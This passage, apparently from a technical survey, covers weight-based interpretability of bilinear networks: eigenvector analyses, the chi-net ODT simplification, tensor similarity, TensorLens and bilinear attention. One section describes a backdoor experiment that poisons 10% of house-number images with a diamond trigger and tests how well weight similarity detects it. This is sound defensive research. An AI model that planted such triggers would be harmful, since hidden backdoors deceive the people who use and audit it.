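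### Strokes and edges in image classifiers

Pearce and colleagues tested the method on the MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Their classifiers had a linear embedding of the pixels, one bilinear layer and a linear map to ten class scores. Each class score is an output direction with its own interaction matrix. Because the embedding is linear, every eigenvector corresponds to a pattern of pixel weights that you can view as an image.

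Each eigenvector's picture has positive and negative regions. An image that overlaps mainly with one region gives a large square, but one that overlaps equally with both gives a small square because their contributions cancel before squaring. This makes an eigenvector a good edge detector, since it responds when one side of a boundary is bright and the other is dark.

For the digit 5, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues were far from zero. The eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues detected the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two detected the bottom segment. The negative eigenvectors, which lower the score, were harder to interpret. They generally responded to features of another digit, such as an upward curve at the top right. In the clothing classifier, the top eigenvector for trousers detected the gap between the legs.

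The same terms can explain individual decisions. One model misclassified a 2 as a 7. The 2 had a flat top stroke and a steep diagonal, so it activated the main eigenvector for 7 more strongly than the eigenvectors for 2, which respond to curves.

These patterns were consistent across training runs. The top eigenvectors from separate runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, and similarity tended to be higher in larger models. Few eigenvectors were needed to classify the digits. In an earlier workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept ten eigenvectors per digit in a model with 300 dimensions and lost less than 1% in accuracy.

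Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to design masks that, when added to an image, should make the classifier predict a different digit. They calculated the masks from the weights, without running the model. They designed each one to activate one eigenvector without activating the others in a chosen set, because eigenvectors for different digits overlap. The masks lowered accuracy more than random rearrangements of the same pixels did, and they moved predictions towards the intended digit. The eigenvectors therefore look like digits and also affect the classifier's decisions.

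### What noise does to the eigenvectors

Without regularisation, the classifiers put large weights on the outer pixels of the image, which are rarely lit in the training data. A researcher can see this sign of overfitting in the weights without testing the model. Pearce and colleagues designed a mask by hand that used only those pixels, and it also caused errors.

Adding random noise to the training images removed these artefacts and made the eigenvectors look more like strokes and digits. It is less clear whether noise also simplifies the layer, because the paper's main text reports that more noise reduces the number of important eigenvectors, but the measurements in its appendix show an increase. According to the appendix, the number falls with weight decay, which penalises large weights during training. Noise therefore appears to make each eigenvector easier to interpret but leave an analyst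 with more of them to inspect.

Regularisation therefore contributes to how interpretable the image results look. The decomposition is exact with or without noise, but training a model with bilinear layers does not guarantee readable eigenvectors.

### Recovering a hidden labelling rule

Most networks learn rules that nobody knows in advance, so explanations of them are hard to check. Pearce and colleagues also used a task with a known answer, taken from a public challenge by Stephen Casper. The challenge provided a network that sorted MNIST images into two classes, and entrants had to work out the rule. The network answered "true" if an image was similar to a particular picture of a 1, or to that picture with light and dark reversed.

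Earlier researchers had solved the challenge using several methods, the original dataset and a hint. The eigenvector method does not work on the challenge's original architecture, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the same rule. They then decomposed the difference between the model's "true" and "false" scores.

One eigenvalue was large and positive, and the rest were close to zero. The main eigenvector matched the hidden picture in one region and its reversed version in the other. Since the reading is squared, a strong match with either raises the "true" score. This eigenvector alone was enough to perform the task. Those with smaller eigenvalues seemed to fit quirks of the training data, and they disappeared with stronger regularisation.

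The model needed biases to learn the rule properly, because it had to compare the similarity with a threshold, and a negative constant provided one. Without biases, the model learned quadratic patterns that did not generalise.

This does recover an algorithm from weights, but the task suits the method unusually well because the rule gives the same answer for a picture and its reversal, just as squaring gives the same result for a vector and its negative. A rule that depended on three separate conditions would not fit into a single eigenvector, and one bilinear layer might not be able to represent it at all.

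### Do the components have to be bilinear?

Two studies found similar image features in layers with activation functions. Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, repeated the image experiments on a gated layer whose activation function grows more slowly for large inputs. The layer's most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with those of a bilinear layer. But the sum of squares no longer gives the layer's exact output. With their settings, when the function's input quadruples from 1 to 4, its output only doubles, from 0.66 to 1.33.

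Belrose and Rigg also found evidence of pairwise features in an ordinary network, a digit classifier with ReLU neurons. They fitted linear and quadratic functions to the network at different points in training. After 500 to 1,000 steps, the linear fit began to get much worse while the quadratic fit stayed about as good, which suggests that the network was starting to use interactions between pairs of pixels. The top quadratic eigenvector for the digit 3 gradually came to look like a 3, then developed visual artefacts late in training.

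A theoretical argument gives bilinear layers a more specific advantage. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, study how an interaction matrix approaches a target matrix during idealised training. If the target consists of independent components with strengths sᵢ, the learned strength cᵢ of each component changes at the rate

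dcᵢ/dt = −(aᵢ² + bᵢ²)(cᵢ − sᵢ)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ measure how much of the two factor matrices already lies along component i. No other component's strength appears in the equation, so the model learns each component separately, and a researcher could remove one without disturbing the rest.

The derivation assumes that training directly minimises the difference between the two matrices and that the learned matrix already lines up with the target's components. Real training compares outputs on a dataset, and correlations between inputs can make the components affect one another. The argument may explain some of the order in small bilinear models, but it does not guarantee separable components in a language model.

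### A negation circuit in a language model

For language, Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with 33 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In a model this deep, the output of a middle layer passes through several more layers before it becomes a word, so word scores are unsuitable as output directions. The researchers instead used the encoder directions of output features, which they found by training sparse autoencoders on the inputs and outputs of the MLPs.

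The output along one of these directions expands into pairs of input features, as an attention score does. If input feature a has activation zₐ and direction fₐ, the output is

Σₐ Σ_b zₐ z_b (fₐᵀQf_b)

The autoencoders allow 30 active features at a time, which gives 465 distinct pairs, counting each feature's interaction with itself.

The researchers describe one circuit in detail. It has two output features in layer 4, which they call "not-good" and "not-bad". Both are active on words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". The first raises the probability of positive words such as "good", "safe" and "nice", and the second raises the probability of negative words such as "bad", "hurt" and "sad". Their directions are almost exactly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

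The not-good feature behaves like an AND gate. It has strong positive interactions between input features for negation and input features that promote negative words. Neither kind has much effect on its own. If the context leads the model to predict "bad" and the current word is "not", the layer shifts the prediction towards "good".

The eigenvalues follow the same pattern as in the hand calculation. Two of them, 0.62 and −0.66, stand out clearly from the rest. The table uses simplified readings, chosen for illustration, to show how two such eigenvectors can produce the circuit.

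| Active input features | Reading on positive eigenvector | Reading on negative eigenvector | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects "bad" | 1 | 1 | −0.04 |
| Negation | 1 | −1 | −0.04 |
| Expects "bad", negation | 2 | 0 | 2.48 |
| Expects "good", negation | 0 | −2 | −2.64 |

In the last row, the feature that predicts "good" points in the opposite direction from the one that predicts "bad", so negation makes the output strongly negative. Pearce and colleagues likewise found that the one positive-sentiment feature among the top interactions had the opposite sign.

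Using only these two eigenvectors, they predicted the activation of the not-good feature on text. The predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with the real activations, and 0.76 when the feature was active. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variance explained, about 44% and 58%. That is a lot for two of 512 eigenvectors, but much of the variation in the feature's strength remains unexplained.

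The circuit is a good example of an interaction that a linear trace would miss, because "not" reverses the effect of the sentiment features instead of adding to it. But the researchers say they cherry-picked it, so it does not show how often such clear circuits occur. They also tested it by correlation, without changing the input features in a running model to see whether the output feature responded as predicted.

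### Low-rank features in larger models

To find out whether other features are as simple, Pearce and colleagues examined layers about two thirds of the way through three models. One was the TinyStories model. The other two, a 12-layer model with 162 million parameters and a 16-layer model with 335 million, were trained on about 32 billion tokens of web text.

The researchers compared each output feature's activation with a prediction from the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65. With two, most features exceeded 0.75, and adding more raised the average further. Low correlations occurred mainly for features with weak activations.

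These figures cover only inputs on which the feature was active. The correlations were generally lower on other inputs, which the researchers attribute to noise. An approximation could therefore match the feature well when it is active and still predict activity when it is not. A good fit from one eigenvector also does not show that the layer combines two features. If v·x is positive on all the relevant inputs, its square may be just a steeper version of a linear detector.

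The results also depend heavily on the autoencoder. Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same layer of the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before, and approximated their features with two eigenvectors.

| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
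| 8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

"Loss recovered" measures how much of the model's performance remains when the autoencoder's output replaces the original activations. The autoencoders differ little on the usual measures, but the average correlation more than triples.

The MLP's weights were the same in all five cases, so low rank depends on the output direction as well as the layer. The improvement with training is encouraging because it suggests that better features have simpler interaction matrices. But someone who used only the first autoencoder would have concluded that two eigenvectors explain very little.

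### How far the weights are enough

Pearce and colleagues conclude that interpretability from weights is "viable, even for large language models". Their evidence supports the narrower claim that, once an analyst has chosen an output direction, the weights give the layer's exact response to every input. In all the language models with more than one layer, however, the directions came from autoencoders trained on activations, as did the input features used to interpret the negation circuit.

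Analyzing a one-layer model depends less on data, because the words themselves can serve as inputs and outputs. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg looked for combinations of an earlier token and the current one that raise the score of a quotation mark in a one-layer TinyStories model. For one attention head, 99 of the 100 strongest combinations were a verb of speech, such as "say" or "whisper", followed by a comma or colon. They found this rule from the weights and the vocabulary, without any sample text.

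Eigenvectors are harder to name in this way. The same researchers decomposed the output direction for "swim", after subtracting the average direction for nine other verbs, and looked at the text that activated each eigenvector most. One responded to sentences about aquatic animals, and a negative one responded to water people don't usually swim in, such as rain, puddles and baths. But the top positive eigenvector responded both to "love to", which a verb often follows, and to putting on clothes, where "swim" can begin "swimsuit".

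Eigenvectors can mix meanings for two reasons. A square responds to both ends of a direction, so an eigenvector for the digit 1 can detect strokes leaning left at one end and right at the other. The eigenvectors of a matrix must also be at right angles, whereas meaningful features often are not. Suppose a layer computes

(a·x)² + (b·x)²

where a and b have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart. The eigenvectors point along a + b and a − b, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. Neither one matches a or b, although those are the directions in the formula. If a and b were at right angles, both eigenvalues would be 1, and any other pair of perpendicular directions in the same plane would be an equally valid answer.

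This limits what one can infer from stable eigenvectors. They may be nearly the same in every training run because the decomposition always produces perpendicular directions, even if the model's features are not perpendicular. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest combining their method with sparse dictionaries, which allow overlapping directions.

The weights do offer a guarantee that data cannot. If an analyst keeps the largest eigenvalues and discards the rest, the error on any input x is at most

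|λ| ‖x‖²

where λ is the largest discarded eigenvalue in absolute terms. This bound applies to inputs that nobody has tested, including ones that an attacker might design. It can be loose, though. For a vector with a squared length of 512, a discarded eigenvalue of 0.01 still allows an error of 5.12. The bound also covers one layer in one direction, and later layers can magnify the error.

### Learning the squares instead

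In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) applied the suggestion about dictionaries to a model's activations rather than an MLP's weights. They trained autoencoders on activations from the language model Qwen 3.5, making each feature a quadratic function of them. In one version, each feature combines the squared projections of the activations onto a few directions from a shared pool, and these directions need not be perpendicular.

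Most features in this version fit well into five dimensions. One feature was positive on "for instance" and "for example" and negative on other uses of "for". This version reconstructed the activations better than one in which each feature was a single square, so some of the model's structure does not reduce to separate directions.

Dropping the requirement that features be orthogonal made individual features less reproducible. An interaction matrix with distinct eigenvalues has only one set of eigenvectors, but individual features agreed by 15–50% between autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training favoured sparsity. The subspaces those features spanned agreed by more than 90% when the sparsity levels were similar, so an analyst can trust the subspace more than any single feature in it.

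Sharkey has since moved to a method that does not require bilinear layers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which Sharkey co-authored, splits the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. The method uses data to learn which pieces the model needs for each input. It then checks the result by removing the supposedly unnecessary pieces in the combinations most likely to change the output.

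## Analysing whole networks of bilinear layers from their weights

Eigenvectors describe a quadratic function exactly, but a network with two bilinear layers in sequence is not quadratic. Two methods extend the analysis to deeper networks. One simplifies a whole network using only its weights, and the other uses the weights to measure how similar two networks are. Researchers have tested both mainly on small networks that recognise digits in photographs of house numbers.

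### How the degree grows with depth

Suppose each input is 0 or 1. A first layer can compute x₁x₂ and pass x₃ on unchanged, by multiplying it by a constant input of 1. A second layer can then multiply the two results to get x₁x₂x₃, a three-way interaction that a single bilinear layer cannot compute.

Each layer multiplies two linear functions of the previous layer's output, so it can double the highest degree. L layers can therefore compute polynomials of degree up to 2^L, which is 16 for four layers. Without the constant input, every term would have degree exactly 2^L. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, warn that such a network would generalise badly because real problems often depend on lower-degree terms, so they include the constant in every layer's input.

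loganriggs says in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* that scaling a direction in the first layer of a network built from products doesn't change which later components it affects, or in what ratios. This is exact only if all the effects have the same degree; mixing degrees makes the ratios depend on the scale. For example, if one component receives x and another receives x², doubling x from 1 to 2 changes the ratio from 1:1 to 1:2.

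The number of coefficients also grows very quickly. In a three-layer network with 256 dimensions and a constant, each output has one coefficient for every choice of eight inputs, or 257⁸, about 1.9 × 10¹⁹. Merging the coefficients that belong to the same product still leaves about 530 trillion, far too many to write out or read.

The network itself is a compact description of the same tensor. Each layer is a small tensor with one output and two inputs, and in every layer above the first, a separate copy of the layer below supplies each input. Three layers therefore unfold into a tree with one copy of the third layer, two of the second, four of the first and eight of the network's input. All copies of a layer share the same weights, so an analyst needs to store only three small tensors. Each has about 17 million entries, all computed from the roughly 132,000 numbers in the layer's two trained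 matrices.

### Orthogonalise, diagonalise, truncate

Dooms and colleagues call a network of this kind a χ-net, short for "compositionally and hierarchically interpretable network". It has a linear embedding, a stack of bilinear layers and a linear map to the outputs. To simplify a χ-net, an analyst has to know which internal directions matter for the whole network.

Decomposing each layer separately can give the wrong answer. Suppose the first layer has two outputs, one ten times as large as the other, and the second layer ignores the large one. A decomposition of the first layer alone would rank the unused output highest. The χ-net algorithm, called ODT after its three steps, avoids this by taking all the layers into account:

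1. **Orthogonalise**, from the input upwards. The analyst factorises each layer's tensor into a part whose outputs are at right angles and equal in size, and a leftover matrix. The next layer absorbs the leftover matrix on both of its inputs. By the end, all the information about size has moved into the final output map, and the network still computes the same function.
2. **Diagonalise**, from the output downwards. At each connection between layers, the analyst computes a matrix that measures how much of the whole network's tensor passes through each direction. Its eigenvectors become the new axes of the connection, and its eigenvalues rank them.
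3. **Truncate**. The analyst keeps the highest-ranked directions at each connection, deletes the rest, and merges the result into the layers on either side.

In the example, the first step moves the factor of ten into the second layer, where it multiplies weights of zero. The second step then gives the unused output an eigenvalue of zero, so it is among the first to be removed.

The algorithm guarantees that the relative error in the tensor of a network with L layers stays below ε if each connection loses at most ε²/(2^(L+1) − 1) of its squared size. For three layers the divisor is 15, so keeping the error below 10% allows each connection to lose about 0.07% of its squared size. The guarantee covers the tensor, which treats all input directions alike, whereas real images occupy a small part of the input space. Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the network's loss to future work.

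Computing time is proportional to the number of layers and to the fourth power of their width, and memory grows with the cube of the width. Dooms and colleagues regard memory as the main obstacle for wide networks. At a width of 4,096, as in Llama 3.1 8B, one layer's tensor would have about 69 billion entries.

### A network that reads house numbers

Dooms and colleagues applied ODT to a three-layer χ-net trained on SVHN, a dataset of digit images cropped from Google Street View. SVHN is harder than MNIST, and a linear model classifies only 23% of its images correctly, compared with about 85% for the χ-net. Deleting about 70% of the χ-net's internal dimensions did not lower its accuracy, and deleting about 90% lowered it only slightly.

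The layers looked far more complicated when decomposed one at a time. The table lists the effective number of dimensions at each connection, a count that gives little weight to unimportant directions.

| Connection | Each layer decomposed separately | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| After the embedding | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| After layer 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| After layer 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| After layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

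The first two figures for ODT are low because the constant dimension dominates. Interactions with it made up about 90% of the size of the interaction matrices in the first two layers. These interactions are linear, so the first two layers mostly add up simple image patterns, such as edges and rough digit shapes, while most of the multiplying happens in the third layer.

This near-linearity let the researchers trace the main eigenvector for each digit in the last layer back to the pixels as if the earlier layers were linear. The resulting images looked like typical digits. The eigenvectors also helped to explain individual decisions. For one image of a 3 that resembled a 9, the largest positive contribution came from a feature for 9, but many small negative contributions lowered the score for 9 until 3 scored slightly higher.

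A network whose early layers are nearly linear is a weak test of a method meant for deep networks. Its tensor can contain terms of degree 8, but most of its structure is close to that of a single quadratic layer. Going from one layer to three raised accuracy by only 1.6 points, which fits this reading. Also, a part that makes up 90% of the weights' size does not necessarily have 90% of their effect on images. Deleting the remaining interactions from the first two layers and measuring accuracy again would show how much they matter. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to contain cross-layer interactions that are harder to interpret.

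The abstract also states that χ-nets "retain equal accuracy" compared with their baselines. The paper's own comparison with ReLU networks shows a consistent gap:

| Layers | χ-net | ReLU network | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% | 1.5 |

With three layers, the χ-net makes about 15% more errors than the ReLU network. More training may not close the gap, because the ReLU networks improved with more passes through the data and the χ-nets sometimes did not.

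### Measuring whether two networks compute the same function

An analyst who has simplified a network needs to know whether the simpler version still computes the same function. Comparing weights does not work, because many sets of weights give the same function. For example, one can reorder the neurons of a bilinear layer, swap L and R, or double L and halve D without changing its function. Comparing outputs on test data avoids that problem but misses any difference that the data does not trigger.

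Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, propose a measure called tensor similarity for networks built from products. It extends the cosine between two vectors to two networks A and B:

similarity = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖), where ⟨A, B⟩ = E[A(x) · B(x)] and ‖A‖² = ⟨A, A⟩

E is the average over random inputs whose entries are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and it equals 1 exactly when one network's output is the same positive multiple of the other's on every input.

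No sampling is necessary, because the average has a formula in terms of the weights. For two bilinear layers with a single output, no biases, and interaction matrices P and Q, it is

E[(xᵀPx)(xᵀQx)] = 2 tr(PQ) + tr(P) tr(Q)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

As a first example, suppose one network computes x₁x₂ with a single neuron, and another computes the same function with two neurons, as (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4. Both have the interaction matrix Q = [0, ½; ½, 0], with tr(Q) = 0 and tr(QQ) = ½. The inner product and both squared norms are therefore 2 × ½ + 0 = 1, so the similarity is 1. Comparing the weights entry by entry would be impossible, because the second network has twice as many neurons.

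For a second example, suppose one network computes x₁² and the other computes x₂². Their matrices are P = [1, 0; 0, 0] and Q = [0, 0; 0, 1]. PQ is zero and both traces are 1, so the inner product is 0 + 1 = 1. Each squared norm is 2 + 1 = 3, which gives a similarity of 1/3. The similarity is positive even though the networks depend on different inputs, because neither output is ever negative and so their product is positive on average over random inputs.

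### What changes in deeper networks

For stacked layers, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues work upwards from the input. At each level they keep a matrix G, which holds the inner product of every output of A's layer with every output of B's. G starts as the identity matrix, and each bilinear layer updates it:

G_new = D_A [(L_A G L_Bᵀ) ⊙ (R_A G R_Bᵀ) + (L_A G R_Bᵀ) ⊙ (R_A G L_Bᵀ)] D_Bᵀ

The diagonal of the last G adds up to the inner product of the two networks. The calculation never builds the full tensor.

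This recipe has no counterpart to the definition's tr(P) tr(Q) term, so its score is not exactly the expected agreement on Gaussian inputs. For example, it would give x₁² and x₂² a similarity of 0 instead of 1/3.

The recipe can also fail to detect that two deep networks compute the same function. Suppose one network computes x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ in its first layer, another computes x₁x₃ and x₂x₄, and each multiplies its two products in its second layer. Both output x₁x₂x₃x₄. But no first-layer product of one network matches any of the other's, so every entry of G that the second layer uses is zero and the similarity is 0. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that this happens because they account for reordered inputs only within each layer. Doing so across the whole network would break the tree structure that makes the calculation possible. For deep networks, a score of 1 still guarantees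 proportional outputs, but a low score does not prove that the functions differ.

### Forgotten digits, modular addition and a backdoor

The first three tests used networks with a single bilinear layer, where these problems with depth do not arise. In one test, the researchers trained a network on the house-number digits 0 to 4, then added the digits 5 to 9 one at a time. They later removed the 9s from the training data, so that the network forgot them, and then brought them back.

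Tensor similarity between checkpoints separated the training stages with 9s from those without. Comparing outputs or raw weights gave a much weaker signal. The researchers could also compare one output at a time, using only the weights that affect it. For the output "9", the checkpoint that had forgotten the digit resembled those that had never learned it. They also took the difference in a separately trained network's weights before and after it learned 9. This difference picked out the same stages even though that network had a different random start, so the measure had evidently detected something about recognising 9s that was not specific to one training run.

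In the second test, a network learned to add two numbers modulo 113, a task with a known solution that represents numbers as waves. The network fitted its training examples almost at once, but its accuracy on new examples jumped from chance to perfect only later. Tensor similarity divided training into three periods: the initial state, memorisation and the final solution. It also showed the network reorganising after the jump, when accuracy no longer changed. The wave frequencies settled only near the end of training.

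The third test used a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The researchers stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the house-number training images and labelled them all "9". The trigger worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images was 81%. For each measure, they calculated a separation score, which is the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the attack minus the average similarity between checkpoints on opposite sides.

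| Measure | What it requires | Separation score |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of outputs on clean images | Clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine between weight matrices | Weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | Weights | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output "9" only | Weights | 0.43 |
| Similarity of outputs on stamped images | Images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity did best among the measures that do not require knowing the trigger, and the output for 9 pointed to the attacked class. However, it is seriously limited as a way to find backdoors because it needs a checkpoint from before the attack and cannot tell an attack from ordinary learning. In the forgotten-digits test, the output for 9 changed just as clearly when the network learned to recognise real 9s. An auditor would learn that something about 9s had changed, but not that the trigger was a black diamond.

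### A small language model, and inputs that are not Gaussian

The fourth test used a language model with two attention layers, no MLPs and 2.9 million parameters. Its attention multiplies two sets of scores instead of applying a softmax, so each layer is a polynomial of degree 5 and the two layers together are a polynomial of degree up to 25. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared 101 checkpoints from training on about 3.9 billion tokens. Tensor similarity showed distinct periods of training separated by sharp transitions. The other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest, although the model's predictions of common word sequences kept changing through most of training.

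One of those other measures was the similarity of outputs on random Gaussian inputs. It should have shown the same pattern as tensor similarity if tensor similarity were the expected agreement on such inputs. The missing trace terms may explain part of the difference. Sampling is another likely cause, because rare, large inputs dominate the average of a high-degree polynomial, and a modest sample would contain few of them.

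The researchers did not work out what the model learned at each transition. In the addition task, too, earlier work had explained the model's solution in terms of waves, and tensor similarity showed when that solution formed. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments show more thoroughly that the method can detect changes than that it can attribute them to specific components.

Assuming Gaussian inputs raises a separate problem, since real inputs follow patterns. Suppose x₂ always equals x₁ in a dataset. Networks that compute x₁x₂ and x₁² then give identical outputs on every example, but their tensor similarity is 0. A score that detects such differences is useful for finding hidden behaviour that ordinary data never triggers. It is misleading for judging whether two networks work alike in practice, because it may reflect weights that don't affect the output on any real input.

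Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared tensor similarity with the similarity of actual outputs in small networks trained to find the second-largest of four numbers. They drew the numbers from nine distributions. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight of them and 0.61 for the ninth. In the ninth, the last number was always −10, so it was almost never the answer and many of the weights had no effect. Language model inputs probably resemble the ninth case more than the others, because text uses only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of token vectors.

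### One function, many sets of features

By design, tensor similarity does not depend on whether a mechanism sits in one neuron or is spread across many. It can therefore show that a simplified network computes the right function, but not that its parts match the original's. Bilinear autoencoders show how much the parts can differ even when the function is the same.

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, trained bilinear autoencoders on activations from Qwen3-0.6B, an ordinary language model. These autoencoders reconstruct all the pairwise products xᵢxⱼ of an activation vector's entries instead of the vector itself. Each feature is a product (ℓ·x)(r·x), and the reconstruction is linear in the pairwise products, so the weights alone are enough to calculate how similar two autoencoders are. Autoencoders of the basic type that differed only in their random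 initialisation were more than 99% similar overall. Those trained with the least and the most pressure towards sparse activations were considerably less similar to each other.

In 2026 work on Qwen 3.5, Dooms and colleagues found much lower agreement between individual features than between the subspaces they span. They suggest asking which decomposition is easiest to interpret at a competitive reconstruction error, rather than which one is true. That is a reasonable aim for describing activations, but an account of a circuit also has to predict the effect of changing one of its parts, and Dooms and colleagues had not yet tested their features by ablation. Mapping the features of one layer onto those of the next and tracing how the model builds them would matter most for deep networks, but Dooms and Gauderis left this step for future work.

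No one has yet used these methods to explain a deep language model. The χ-net researchers wrote on their project website, CompInterp (2025), that the extension to transformers was under way. In *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, a survey of the wider field, Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) count only a handful of recent works that analyse a language model through its multilinear structure.

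### A new tensor for every input

An ordinary transformer has no fixed tensor, because softmax, normalisation and the usual activation functions are not polynomials. *TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) instead computes a separate tensor for each input. It holds the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values on that input, as in an attribution graph, and replaces each activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. For Swish, this ratio is the sigmoid, which RelP also freezes.

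Every component then becomes a linear map, and multiplying these maps together gives a single linear map for the whole model. This map has a weight connecting each entry of each input token's vector to each entry of each output token's vector. For 128 tokens with 768 entries each, that is about 9.7 billion weights. Memory limited the experiments to models of up to 1 billion parameters.

The tensor of a χ-net contains the products themselves and holds for every input. *TensorLens* absorbs the products into values frozen at a particular input. For example, if a model computes x², the version frozen at x = 3 multiplies its input by 3. This correctly gives 9 at x = 3, but at x = 3.1 it gives 9.3 instead of 9.61, so it predicts only about half of the change.

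Atad and colleagues prove a bound on this kind of error, but it offers little reassurance because it includes the actual change in the model's output and would hold for any linear map that gives the right answer at the original input.

The experiments are better evidence. The researchers masked the input tokens that their tensor ranked as most important and measured how much the model's final representation changed. In the image model DeiT-Base, their best version scored above 0.82, while eight other ways of combining attention matrices all scored below 0.6. In BERT, their best version scored 0.158 and the others scored below 0.09. Results were less conclusive for models that predict the next token, as most current language models do.

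Part of the tensor carries over from one input to another. In Pythia-1B, Atad and colleagues averaged the tensors from three examples of a relation, such as occupation and workplace, and applied the average to new examples. On most relations, the averaged tensor matched the model's own answer more often than an earlier gradient-based method did. On others, such as the typical age of people in an occupation, both methods did little better than guessing.

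## The cost of training transformers built only from products

Tensor similarity and the χ-net algorithm work only on networks built entirely from sums and products. To meet that condition, a transformer needs replacements for both its gated MLPs and its softmax attention, which make it a "tensor transformer". Few people would want one that learned much more slowly than an ordinary model. In 2026, Logan Riggs trained four language models of about 500 million parameters to measure the difference. The model with both replacements needed about 4% more data than an ordinary model to reach the same loss.

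### Attention without a softmax

Replacing the MLP is simple, because removing Swish from a SwiGLU layer leaves a bilinear layer. Attention needs more change, because the softmax is not a polynomial. Bilinear attention drops it, gives each head two sets of queries and keys, and multiplies the two scores:

Aᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ)(q′ᵢ · k′ⱼ)

The whole pattern is therefore the entrywise product of two attention patterns. The head uses Aᵢⱼ directly as the weight on token j's value vector. Each weight has degree 4 in the input and the value vector has degree 1, so their product gives the layer degree 5.

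Suppose an attention head compares a token with three earlier ones using two patterns. The first pattern gives scores of 2, 2 and −1, and the second gives 3, 0 and −2. Multiplying each token's two scores gives weights of 6, 0 and 2. The second token gets no attention because one of its scores is 0. The third gets a positive weight because both its scores are negative, just as a bilinear neuron gives a positive output when both its readings are negative.

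The attention weights do not have to add up to one, and changing one does not affect the others, so the self-repair that occurs within softmax heads cannot happen here. An analyst can also expand the attention weight itself into features, whereas in a softmax head only the score can be expanded this way. The weight's expansion is longer, though. If each token has 30 active features, each score has 900 terms, and the product of two scores has up to 810,000.

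Riggs calls multiplying two attention patterns, each with its own queries and keys, the second-dumbest way to build attention from products. The dumbest is to square a single pattern, which is the same operation with the two sets of queries and keys forced to be equal.

### Linear cost and limited rank

The cost of ordinary attention grows with the square of the text's length, because every token compares itself with every earlier one. Bilinear attention allows a shortcut. If queries and keys have d entries, multiplying out the two dot products gives

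(q · k)(q′ · k′) = Σₐ Σ_b (qₐ q′_b)(kₐ k′_b)

Let q̃ be the list of all d² products qₐq′_b, and k̃ the matching list for the keys. The weight is then a single dot product, q̃ᵢ · k̃ⱼ, and the head's output for token i becomes

Σⱼ (q̃ᵢ · k̃ⱼ) vⱼ = (Σⱼ vⱼ k̃ⱼᵀ) q̃ᵢ

The matrix in brackets does not depend on the query. It has d rows and d² columns, and the model can build it up by adding one term per token. Each token therefore takes about d³ multiplications, however long the text is. This does not work with a softmax because the exponential of a dot product does not split into a finite number of such terms.

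For n tokens, the shortcut takes about nd³ multiplications and ordinary attention about n²d, ignoring constant factors. The two are equal when n = d². With a head dimension d of 128, which Riggs takes from the model DeepSeek-V3, that is 16,384 tokens. (The post mistakenly gives the crossover as 1,600, though its own calculation gives 16,000.) At a million tokens, the shortcut needs about 61 times fewer multiplications.

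The running matrix also takes less memory than an ordinary head's keys and values beyond about 8,200 tokens. It holds d³ numbers, about 2.1 million per head at this size, while an ordinary head stores a key and a value for every token, a total of 256 numbers per token.

The same algebra limits what a head can express. Stacking the lists q̃ and k̃ for all tokens gives two matrices with d² columns each, and the attention pattern is the product of one with the transpose of the other. Its rank, the number of independent rows, is therefore at most d². This limit matters only when there are more than d² tokens, which is also when the shortcut starts to save computation. A softmax pattern can have as many independent rows as there are tokens. If each of 20,000 tokens attends only to itself, the pattern has rank 20,000. Without the mask that hides later tokens, a bilinear head with d = 128 cannot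 produce this pattern exactly, because its rank is at most 128² = 16,384.

On shorter texts, the more relevant difference is how sharply a head can concentrate its attention. If two tokens have scores of 10 and 5, a softmax gives the first about 148 times as much weight as the second, while squaring the scores gives it four times as much. Bilinear attention tends to produce denser patterns, which gives an analyst more token pairs to follow.

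### Four models of 500 million parameters

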